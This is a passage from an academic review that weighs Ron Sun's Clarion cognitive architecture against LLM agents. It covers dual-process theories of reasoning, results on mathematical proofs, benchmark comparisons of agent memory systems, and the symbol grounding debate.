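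A system based on the two-system picture has had less success on ARC-AGI, another kind of reasoning test. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a solver that uses learned hunches to guide a search through explicit rules. It solved 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached about 76% on a different set from the same benchmark in December 2024. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver costs far less to run and beat GPT-4 on a simpler version of the test, so it may still be a good model of people, even though it is not a strong reasoner.

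Its method stores symbolic structure in long lists of numbers, the format neural networks use. To represent a small dog, it combines a list for "size" with one for "small", combines "species" with "dog", and adds the results. An inverse operation on the sum then recovers "small", plus some noise, which the program removes by choosing the closest list it knows. Symbolic structure can therefore be stored in the same format as a neural network's data, without a separate part, and the division between Clarion's levels is one design among several.

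### Olympiad proofs and research mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into formal language, and a symbolic checker or deduction engine took part in the search for proofs. The next year an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of that year's six problems without a symbolic component. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and human graders marked the proofs. The OpenAI model had no tools.

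Work in research mathematics has since gone further, and formal proofs have returned in a different role. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no arrangement of additions and multiplications gives a quick way to calculate the permanent.

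The proofs show that the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n for any k. An earlier AI proof, which Aaronson called his favourite of several results in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, gave a bound for the permanent of only about n² log log n.

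Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The paper is 70 pages long and the Lean version 73,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). 新智元 also points out that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Someone who understands both statements has to compare them.

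### What happens without the checker

These results have at least three possible interpretations. The first is that the network reasons explicitly, and the steps it writes out are the deliberate process that Sun said LLMs lacked. The second is that the network and the proof checker form a two-part system much like the one Sun recommends, in which the network generates candidates and the symbolic part accepts or rejects them. The third, Sun's 2025 reply, is that the network has highly trained intuition like a logician's, and that good reasoning "alone is not indicative of involving more than intuition".

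The first two readings predict different results for a model that works without a checker. If the network itself does the reasoning, the model should still solve the same kinds of problem, with a few more errors. If the checker does an essential part, errors should accumulate as arguments lengthen, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. The planning tests and the Olympiad favour the first reading for arguments of up to a few pages or several hundred steps, because the models worked alone and graders marked their answers only afterwards.

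In research proofs, Lean contributed to the reasoning if it rejected draft after draft and Claude repaired each one. If Claude had a complete argument before translating it into Lean, Lean only confirmed the result. A fair experiment would have one model attempt many research problems with Lean and many without it, and then check all the proofs in Lean.

The second reading also supports Sun less than it first appears to. He describes a cycle in which explicit thought prepares a problem, implicit thought suggests a solution, and explicit thought checks it. A model that writes proofs and submits them to Lean follows a similar cycle. But Lean only accepts or rejects what it receives. It is not a theory of the mind, and it doesn't choose what to work on, store past attempts or direct the network.

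No score a model achieves without the checker could count against Sun's reading, because intuition can be as good as training makes it. But in 2024 he cited LLMs' lapses in logic as evidence that they resemble intuition. If those lapses are evidence for his view, the disappearance of most of them ought to be at least some evidence against it.

Evidence about how the models work could still decide the matter, since Sun's theory separates the two kinds of process by their inner workings. He describes intuition as, among other things, needing no step-by-step control and making little use of working memory. Reasoning models fit both descriptions poorly, because they can write out very long working before they answer. When Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer working, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

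The intermediate steps also seem to affect the result. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training, giving both the same total number of tokens so that the ordinary models could make many short attempts. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. This suggests that a long chain of steps has a benefit that many short attempts do not.

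Sun might reply that a reasoning model's working is a stream of intuitions, because the same network produces every word of it. But the explicit level in his new version of Clarion works with sentences too. If sentences that a system writes down, reads back and corrects count as explicit thought in Clarion, it is hard to see why they shouldn't in a reasoning model. A stronger objection would be that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Shojaee and colleagues cite studies in which a model's working and its final answer disagreed. Researchers can test this by altering a step in the working and checking whether the answer changes to match.

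### Reasons to keep the symbols separate anyway

None of these results affects Sun's fallback argument, that people can inspect and control a separate symbolic part and teach it something in one step.

A machine can check a symbolic part, but a person may find it no easier to follow than a well-written explanation from an LLM. In mathematics, for example, one formal proof runs to 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's version runs to about 440,000. With such a proof, people can be certain that each step is valid, but they have to get their understanding from the prose paper. A short list of rules for handling refunds would be easier to follow.

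The separate symbolic part does best at control. Lean rejects any invalid proof step, however persuasive the network's text is, and a classical planner cannot produce an illegal move. This works because proofs and plans have exact standards. Shojaee and colleagues note that step-by-step checking may not be possible in less structured fields. Most of what people ask of an LLM, such as advice on a difficult letter, falls in those fields.

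The 2025 models' failure to benefit from a written algorithm is good evidence for Sun's view of teaching in one step. A program follows a new rule exactly from the first time. An LLM given the rule in its prompt will probably follow it, and probably better now than in 2025, but it is more likely to slip as the number of steps grows. Sun also says that prompting is not true one-shot learning, presumably because the model doesn't retain the rule once the prompt is gone. An agent that saves the rule as code avoids both problems.

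The fallback therefore supports giving LLMs access to exact tools where exactness matters. It gives less support to a permanent symbolic level with its own facts, rules and learning methods, since an LLM that writes and runs programs can have exact rules without one. Whether readable rules make a powerful system safer depends on more than reasoning.

### If the two-system picture is wrong

Sun assigns LLMs to one kind of process, which assumes that the mind has two kinds. Psychologists have long argued about whether it does, and even supporters of the idea disagree about where to draw the line, as the history in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) shows. In the theory that Jonathan Evans developed in the 1980s, a heuristic process first selects the relevant information and an analytic process then reasons about it. Seymour Epstein's 1994 version contrasted a rational system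 with an emotional one. An engineer who followed Evans would build a pipeline in which one process feeds the next, whereas Clarion's levels often work at the same time.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were too vague to test. Their supporters had not said what would make two systems separate, and many of the supposed either-or differences, such as fast versus slow, are matters of degree. A single system could explain much of the evidence.

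David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a related argument in 2018. Dual-process theories expect a mental process to be either unconscious, unintentional, effortless and uncontrollable, or the opposite on all four. These features can combine in 16 ways, and Melnikoff and Bargh saw no good evidence that only two are common. A skilled typist, for example, types intentionally but with hardly any effort or awareness of individual keys.

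Evans and Keith Stanovich had already answered the earlier critics in 2013. They gave up the claim that all the features must occur together and defined each type by only a few. Type 1 processing runs by itself and does not need working memory. Type 2 processing uses working memory and lets people reason about hypothetical situations. Other features, such as speed and bias, are typical but not required. This definition answers much of Melnikoff and Bargh's later objection, but it leaves a more modest theory.

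Wim De Neys has questioned whether intuition and deliberation each produce their own kind of answer. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. The traditional account is that people who get it right deliberate and override their first intuition. De Neys and his colleagues asked people to answer quickly while remembering something else, then let them think again. Many of those whose final answer was right had also been right the first time.

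This finding supports Sun's reply about trained logicians, because it shows that intuition can get logical problems right. But if human intuition can do that, logical reasoning is no longer a distinct role for the symbolic level, and the human mind gives Sun weaker grounds for adding one.

Another view explains the difference between quick and considered judgements by time alone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a 2007 proposal that both kinds of social judgement come from the same network weights, with less or more time to reflect. People who rehearse digits while they judge still reach the judgement but produce less reasoning to justify it. A reasoning model fits this account well, since it can answer at once or after long working with the same weights. The resemblance doesn't show that the human mind works this way.

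Sun can reply that some of these criticisms don't apply to him, because he distinguishes the processes mainly by how they represent knowledge, not by speed. But he also links symbolic representation with rule-following, effort and heavy use of working memory, and reasoning models separate these features. Their knowledge is distributed over billions of weights, yet they work step by step and can follow strict rules for hundreds of steps. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) argues that dual-process accounts often confuse how the mind stores knowledge with how it uses it, and this criticism seems to apply here too.

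The practical case for exact tools doesn't depend on this psychology. Connecting a theorem prover to an LLM would be worthwhile however many systems the mind has, because the prover catches errors that the network makes. The dispute does matter for Clarion's particular design, which has an implicit and an explicit level in each of four subsystems. If people do not have two kinds of process, that design has to be justified by its results, compared with those of agents that simply combine a reasoning model with a checker and a programming language.

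## Does memory have to be designed on the human pattern?

Sun's January 2024 list of shortcomings also included memory. In 2025 he still described episodic and working memory as "usually absent inside of LLMs", and he gave the new Clarion separate memory stores to compensate. Engineers have meanwhile built many kinds of memory around LLMs, some modelled on the human mind and some not, so researchers can compare them directly.

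### What a language model has in place of human memory

An LLM's weights hold what it learned in training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Its context window is the text it can process at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any reasoning it has written out. The harness can keep other material in files or databases, but a stored item affects an answer only if the harness copies it into the context window.

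| Human memory | Nearest equivalent in an LLM agent | What changes it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context window | Every word that the user, the tools or the LLM adds |
| Episodic | Saved conversations and logs | New records from the harness |
| Semantic | Weights, plus saved notes | New or edited notes |
| Procedural | Weights, plus saved instructions and code | New or edited instructions and code |

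An LLM without a harness resembles a patient with amnesia. People whose hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, no longer works may not remember whether they have had breakfast. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* describes how they can still hold an intelligent conversation using what they knew before the injury. Sun is right that the network itself keeps no record of past conversations, but most people use an LLM through a product that does. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude now remember preferences and past conversations between sessions.

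The claim about working memory is weaker, because the context window already serves much of the same function. For each token, the network compares a query with a key for every earlier token and returns a mixture of the earlier tokens' contents, weighted by how well each key matches the query. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as content-based memory retrieval. The window is also far larger than human working memory, which holds only a few items. In one of Goel and colleagues' baselines, the agent used 98,000 to 238,000 tokens per question on tests of recall.

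A large context window still has drawbacks. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a long, unmanaged context dilutes the relevant information, slows the model down and weakens its attention.

### Clarion's stores and ACT-R's activation

Clarion's working memory has a limited number of slots, each of which holds a piece of text for a fairly short time. Its episodic memory is a list of time-stamped records of situations, actions and results. The agent can retrieve matching records with a partial description, such as "in a kitchen, looking for a knife". Clarion also writes summaries that each cover several tasks, and it trains neural networks on the records to predict what will follow an action, so that the agent can rehearse a plan before carrying it out.

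Records of early attempts at a task fade fastest, those of the final attempt more slowly, and summaries slowest of all. This part of Clarion originally included a store of recent experiences, which later versions dropped, according to *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*.

Clarion controls forgetting with base-level activation, an idea it shares with ACT-R. In ACT-R the activation of a fact is

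B = ln(Σ t^−0.5)

where t is the time in seconds since each past use of the fact, and the sum runs over all its uses. Suppose that an agent used one fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032, which add up to 0.448, so B is −0.803. A second fact, which the agent used only once, 5 seconds ago, has a single term of 0.447 and a B of −0.805. The two facts are almost exactly level.

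If the agent uses neither fact for another 100 seconds, the first fact's activation drops to −1.63 and the second's to −2.33. The second fact's activation came entirely from one recent use, which has lost most of its effect, whereas the contribution of the first fact's oldest use has hardly changed (from 0.032 to 0.030). The effect of repeated use therefore lasts longer than that of a single recent use. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to e^−B when nothing else differs, so recalling the second fact would now take about twice as long as recalling the first.

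ACT-R also adds activation from the current situation, called spreading activation. Each cue, such as a word in the question, raises the activation of the facts linked to it. The cues share a fixed total of activation, and a cue linked to many facts raises the activation of each one less.

### Retrieval by meaning

Most agents find memories by similarity of meaning, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls the dominant approach. A neural network turns each stored passage and the question into embeddings, and the harness fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An old passage that nobody has reread is as easy to find as one stored this morning. Base-level activation, by contrast, depends only on when the agent used a fact, not on what the question is about.

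Retrieval by meaning has trouble with changes over time. Milosevic (2026), in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, gives the example of a researcher who sets a significance threshold of 0.05 in message 20 and tightens it to 0.001 in message 115. If the researcher later asks for the current threshold, plain retrieval may return either message, because both are about thresholds. Plain retrieval correctly answered 80–85% of Milosevic's questions about the early history but none about the current state.

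It also misses facts whose relevance depends on other knowledge. Suppose a user once mentioned taking the blood thinner warfarin and now asks for a spinach salad recipe. Spinach can interfere with warfarin, but the two messages have little in common. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested such indirect links. Systems recalled up to 100% of stored facts when asked for them directly, but no system that relied on retrieval scored above 16% when it had to apply the same facts to questions that didn't mention them.

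In principle, spreading activation could connect spinach to warfarin through a shared link to vitamin K. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an agent memory called SYNAPSE that works this way and reports gains on questions that require several linked facts. But this kind of retrieval can only follow links that are already in the graph. *Keep It InMind* tested HippoRAG 2, which also follows links through a graph of facts, and none of the dedicated memory systems in that study scored above 14.4%.

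*Generative Agents*, from 2023, combined these ideas by scoring each memory from 0 to 1 for recency, importance and relevance, then adding the three scores. When one of its game characters is wondering what to bring to a party, the memory of passing a cat an hour ago might score 0.9 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.2 for relevance, a total of 1.2. Last week's promise to bake the cake might score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 2.0, so the character remembers the promise.

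Recency in that system depends only on when the character last retrieved the memory. So a fact retrieved once, 5 seconds ago, keeps a higher recency score than one retrieved three times, most recently 10 seconds ago, until the character retrieves the second one again. Sun's version measures recency by base-level activation, which also takes repeated use into account.

### Does fading help?

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) describes a memory system in which unused facts fade. An LLM extracts short facts from each turn of a conversation. Each fact starts with a weight of 1, which falls exponentially with every turn the fact goes unused. Retrieving the fact restores its weight and slows its later decline. A fact about current circumstances drops out of the main store after 46 turns without use, or after 206 if it has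 been retrieved ten times. Faded facts move to an archive, but facts about who the user is never fade.

They compared this system with plain retrieval from the transcript on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long synthetic conversations. On the four types of question that researchers usually report, the system with fading scored 71.4% and plain retrieval scored 64.6%. With the fifth type included, the scores were 63.4% and 61.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

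The gains came mainly from converting relative dates to actual ones. When a speaker says "two weekends ago", the system stores the actual date, whereas plain retrieval later finds the phrase without the date of the conversation. The system did worse on questions that depend on wording, because the extracted facts don't preserve the wording. A remark that a novel was gripping is stored only as the fact that the speaker read it.

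Fading seems to have contributed little. When Edogun and colleagues let the fading weights influence how the system ranked facts, a measure of how often the retrieved facts contained the answer fell by 5.3 points, so they turned this off. They still credit fading with controlling what stays in the main store. But the system also searches the archive for every question, so a faded fact is nearly as easy to find as a fresh one.

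A second test gave more support to fading. *Caching for the Future* (2026) models memory on that of scrub jays, birds that hide food and keep track of when it will spoil, and lets different types of fact expire at different rates. Removing this decay changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points but reduced a separate measure of generalisation from +10.8 to +1.9.

Forgetting may be useful to a person who cannot search a lifetime of memories quickly. A computer can easily store old facts, and mainly has to identify which of two conflicting facts is current. A date on each fact is often enough for that.

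Users sometimes need an agent to forget something completely, which gradual fading doesn't achieve either. Goel and colleagues asked agents to erase particular facts from memory. The best system complied with 47% of the requests, and three of the five complied with none. Every system carried out less than 4% of requests to change a fact.

### Does consolidation help?

People turn repeated experiences into general knowledge. Someone who has seen ducks, robins and crows knows that birds have wings without having to remember any particular bird. Many agents imitate this process, which psychologists call consolidation, by having an LLM rewrite a set of notes after each task.

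Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether an LLM's notes stay useful when it keeps revising them. They used 19 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it draw lessons from them, revising its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, using its notes, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions in a single pass, it solved every puzzle.

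They then ran a longer test on similar puzzles to find out which part of the process did the damage.

| What GPT-5.4 did with its experience | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0 |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the full attempts and wrote no notes | 76.6 |

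The model did better the less it reworked its record. Errors in one version of its notes carry over into the next and build up. In a simulated online shop, for example, one stored lesson led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that lesson raised the success rate.

Stronger models delay the decline but don't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models manage their own notes, and all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 started lower, at 40%, rose to 58% and fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end.

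Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the human pattern is wrong. They cite a theory that the brain has one store that records episodes quickly and another that slowly extracts what those episodes have in common. An agent that rewrites its notes after every event and discards the originals merges the two stores. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and generalising from them only occasionally. They expect generalisation to become necessary because the records grow without limit.

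This recommendation supports Clarion's separate stores but not its forgetting rates. Clarion forgets detailed records of early attempts first and keeps summaries longest, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that, with current LLMs, the details are the part worth keeping.

Tests adapted from psychology also favour keeping the original record. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts experiments on human memory, including some where similar facts interfere with one another or misleading information arrives later. An LLM with the full history in its context answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. Systems that merged or rewrote memories often lost track of where a fact came from, which makes it harder to tell a reliable statement from a misleading one.

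### Does it help to separate the stores?

Milosevic's own system divides memory in two. It keeps the last ten messages word for word, and a second LLM maintains a growing profile of facts from the whole conversation. Once a conversation reached 10,000 messages, it no longer fitted into the context window, so an LLM that relied on the full text failed. The divided memory still answered 70–85% of questions correctly and used 62% fewer tokens than the 120,000 at which the full text overflowed. It answered questions about numbers and times better than plain retrieval did, but did worse on questions about the distant past.

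These results show that some form of selection is essential when the history doesn't fit in the context window. However, the baseline failed because its window was too small, and some LLMs now have windows of more than a million tokens.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, borrowed a different distinction from ACT-R, the one between knowing facts and knowing how to do things. Their agent stores statements about its surroundings ("objects inside closed containers are not visible until the container is opened") separately from advice about what to do under given conditions. When two pieces of advice conflict, an LLM looks for the condition that makes each of them right and writes a single rule that includes it. They report that adding this design to an existing method for learning skills raised its score on SOP-Bench, a test of following set procedures, by 15.4 percentage points, and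 that two stores worked better than one.

This is some of the better evidence that a distinction from a cognitive architecture can help an agent. But Pei and colleagues use only the distinction, not ACT-R's activation or timing, and programmers have long separated data from procedures without help from psychology.

*eMEM* (2026) describes a memory for agents that act in a physical space, with ten tools for searching by place, time and meaning. The system beat plain retrieval by 19 points overall, and a baseline in the style of *Generative Agents* by less. On the test of how well memories last, that baseline, which gives recent memories more weight, scored 83.3%, below plain retrieval at 86.1% and the full system at 97.2%.

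### Comparisons with plain baselines

Goel and colleagues compared several memory systems with an agent that simply kept as much recent history as would fit in a fixed part of its context. The same LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered the questions for every system. Mem0 extracts short facts and updates them, and Letta has an LLM manage its own notes and archive. HippoRAG 2 keeps passages word for word and links the people and things in them. MilaMem, the researchers' own system, also stores the original text and marks outdated entries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

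| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM (longest histories) | STALE (outdated facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| Recent history in context | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 | 69.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The simple baseline won when histories were short enough but lost badly on longer ones. On the longest histories, the two systems that keep the original text did better than the two that condense it. Each figure comes from a single run of one configuration, so small gaps mean little.

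HippoRAG 2 takes its name and basic idea from a theory that the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored elsewhere in the brain. Its results may therefore count in favour of brain-inspired design, although library catalogues use indexes too. It was also slow, taking 1,533 seconds per question on LongMemEval, mostly to store information, while the simple baseline took less than 3.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems against plain retrieval, which searches the original history twice. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, plain retrieval answered 90% of the questions correctly, while the full history in context and the best memory systems each scored 84%. But on MINT-Eval, which has harder questions that involve combining evidence, the full history scored 39.7%, two of the memory systems about 38%, and plain retrieval 34.5%.

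He and colleagues found that the memory systems lost details while building their stores and made the surviving details harder to find. When one system, SimpleMem, could search the original history as well as its own notes, its LongMemEval score with a smaller model rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% for plain retrieval. Built memories can therefore be useful alongside the original text.

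Baseline scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. With the same LLM, keeping the history in context scored 51% on LongMemEval in Goel and colleagues' tests and 84% in He and colleagues'. The two groups allowed the model different amounts of reasoning and asked different numbers of questions, 500 and about 100. A memory system can easily look good when compared with a weak version of this baseline.

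### Learning what to remember

An agent can learn what to remember without a designer deciding for it. Reinforcement learning can teach this by rewarding an LLM whenever its stored memories lead to a correct answer. Memory-R1 trains an LLM this way to add, update or delete memory entries, or leave them unchanged. Fan and Lan grade how deeply a system implements a mechanism, and they give AgeMem, another system trained this way, their highest grade because its experience changes how it later manages memory.

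He and colleagues tested two other systems with trained policies, Mem-T and Memory-R2. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, they scored 78% and 79%, well below plain retrieval at 90%. On MINT-Eval, Mem-T did better than plain retrieval (38.4% against 34.5%), but Memory-R2 did much worse (22.9%). Memory-R2 had kept only 73% of a sample of facts fully intact. These results show that training a memory policy doesn't by itself make it better than keeping the text, though they don't establish how Memory-R1 or AgeMem would do.

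### Learning after deployment

An agent can remember facts, such as a customer's address, without getting better at its job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement using tasks with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

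The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has captured 0.15 of a possible gain of 0.60, or 25%. The best result across six tasks was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved by keeping its whole history in context. The same model captured 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. ACE, which updates a set of lessons after each problem, captured 8.6% and was the most expensive system to run. Agents often held on to mistaken early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them.

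*Always-On Agents* (2026) collects several other studies in which purpose-built memory failed to help agents learn or made them worse. The models in Asawa and colleagues' test date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may achieve more of the gain.

Stored text works well for things someone can state, such as a database's conventions, a user's preferences, a corrected fact or a procedure written as code. It works less well for general ability. Goel and colleagues also gave agents a series of hard mathematics and science problems, and tasks that require calling software functions, to see whether experience with earlier ones helped with later ones. Without memory, the agent solved 80.4%, and no memory system raised this by more than 1.33 points. Notes can remind an LLM to check its units, but they probably can't give it a skill it lacks. Clarion's implicit level learns such skills by practice.

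The equivalent of practice for an LLM is a change to its weights. Sun's design calls for training the model on stored episodes, which risks catastrophic forgetting. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites sparse memory fine-tuning as one way to limit the forgetting. This method adds trainable memory slots to the network and updates only those that respond more strongly to the new material than to ordinary text.

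Updating the weights during use was still mainly a research topic in 2026, and none of the systems compared above did it. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers usually judge such methods by how well the model predicts text, absorbs inserted facts or performs a new task after training on examples, none of which directly tests whether the model improves through doing its work. Developers mostly update weights by training and releasing a new model, which doesn't teach an agent the habits of a particular office.

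Rewriting notes can also damage experience stored as text, as Zhang and colleagues found with their puzzles. But a person can read a note, correct it or restore an earlier version, whereas a set of weights has no comparable entry to correct. This is a practical reason to keep facts about users in text and change the weights only for skills. The division resembles ACT-R's separation of facts from procedures, but the reason for it here is that people need to be able to correct and delete what a system stores about them.

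## Does a cognitive architecture connect words to the world?

An agent's stored notes are useful only if the words in them are about something. Critics of LLMs doubt that they are, because a network that learned from text has been trained only on words, not on the things they name. Critics raised this objection before LLMs existed, first against symbolic AI, the tradition that produced Soar and ACT-R.

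### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word leads only to more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) illustrate symbolic AI with SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks on command. In SHRDLU, "block" corresponds to a kind of virtual object only because the programmer made that connection.

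Harnad's remedy was to tie symbols to two kinds of representation that come from the senses. One records the shapes that objects project onto the eye, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to supply both, which would make the system a hybrid of networks and symbols. Not every word has to be grounded directly, because someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. Harnad and his colleagues later estimated that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. In *Language writ large* he holds that LLMs lack even these words, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from regularities in language itself.

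Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts it and answers in place of each castaway. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions. The prediction has therefore held up poorly, but Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus means nothing by its messages does not depend on its giving bad answers.

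Bender and Koller defined meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a similar argument. "I'm at the bank" could be about a river or about money, and the speaker's intention settles which. If an LLM has no intentions, only the reader can settle it.

Psychologists who study grounded cognition hold that concepts get their meaning from perception and action, though not necessarily from the body alone. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes concepts as also shaped by a person's situation, such as which way the head is turned, and by constant features of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity.

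Other theorists go much further and say that grounding requires a living body. Anthony Chemero argued in 2023 that LLMs differ from human cognition because they have no bodies. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) treats grounding as something living organisms achieve. On this view, an organism has to keep itself alive, so food and danger matter to it in a way that nothing matters to a program. The Gradient's *Grounding Large Language Models in a Cognitive Foundation* (2023) similarly traces purpose back to the first cells in which a sensor became connected to something that moved. But it doesn't make life a requirement, because it concludes that engineers can give a robot goals by training it to treat some events as more important to predict than others.

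If the strongest claim is right, Sun's remedy fails to connect words to the world, just as an LLM does. Clarion has drives such as achievement, but they are numbers in a program that will not die if they go unmet. Adding a camera would not change this.

### Sensing a thing and referring to it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that people use "grounding" for several relations. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sensory and motor representations inside the same system, as when "football" is tied to the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing itself, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both refer to the city. They think only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because linking "football" to a stored image connects one representation to another without explaining what makes the image an image of football.

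To show that a system can have one without the other, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network's words would be richly tied to sights and movements, but it would have learned from recordings of other people's lives, just as an LLM learns from text that other people wrote. They accept that the recordings hold far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

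They take two conditions for referential grounding from mainstream theories of representation. An internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information. For example, some neurons at the back of the brain respond to edges in a scene, and natural selection kept them because they do. The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. A neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected for, whereas smoke without fire is not an error because smoke has no such function.

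Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that LLMs can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities. After learning to predict text, chatbots get further training that rewards accurate answers, which strengthens the internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, because these help it predict the next move.

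The step from rewards to facts seems the weakest. Human raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so they will also reward a mistake they share. The argument is stronger where a program checks the answer, as in training reasoning models on mathematics and code.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their summary of the argument, raised a different problem. Engineers also tune an oven's temperature controller and keep the settings that work. If that history is enough for reference, the controller refers to temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they say that having representations doesn't require a mind or understanding. But the more such devices count as referring, the less it means to say that LLMs are grounded. A model could refer to kitchens in this sense and still have poor hunches about them.

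Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that LLMs have it, and argues that language tests cannot tell real grounding from mastery of language. Ellie Pavlick takes a more practical approach in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. If models trained only on text and models that also had sensory input form measurably different concepts, data about people can show which models are closer to the human mind. If their concepts do not differ, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question.

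### What models miss when they learn from text

Sun relies on Coelho Mollo and Millière to argue that text-only LLMs are grounded enough to have intuition, and he supports this with studies of similarity judgements. Besides the study on colour, he cites one in which a text-only model predicted how alike people find visual scenes, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.8.

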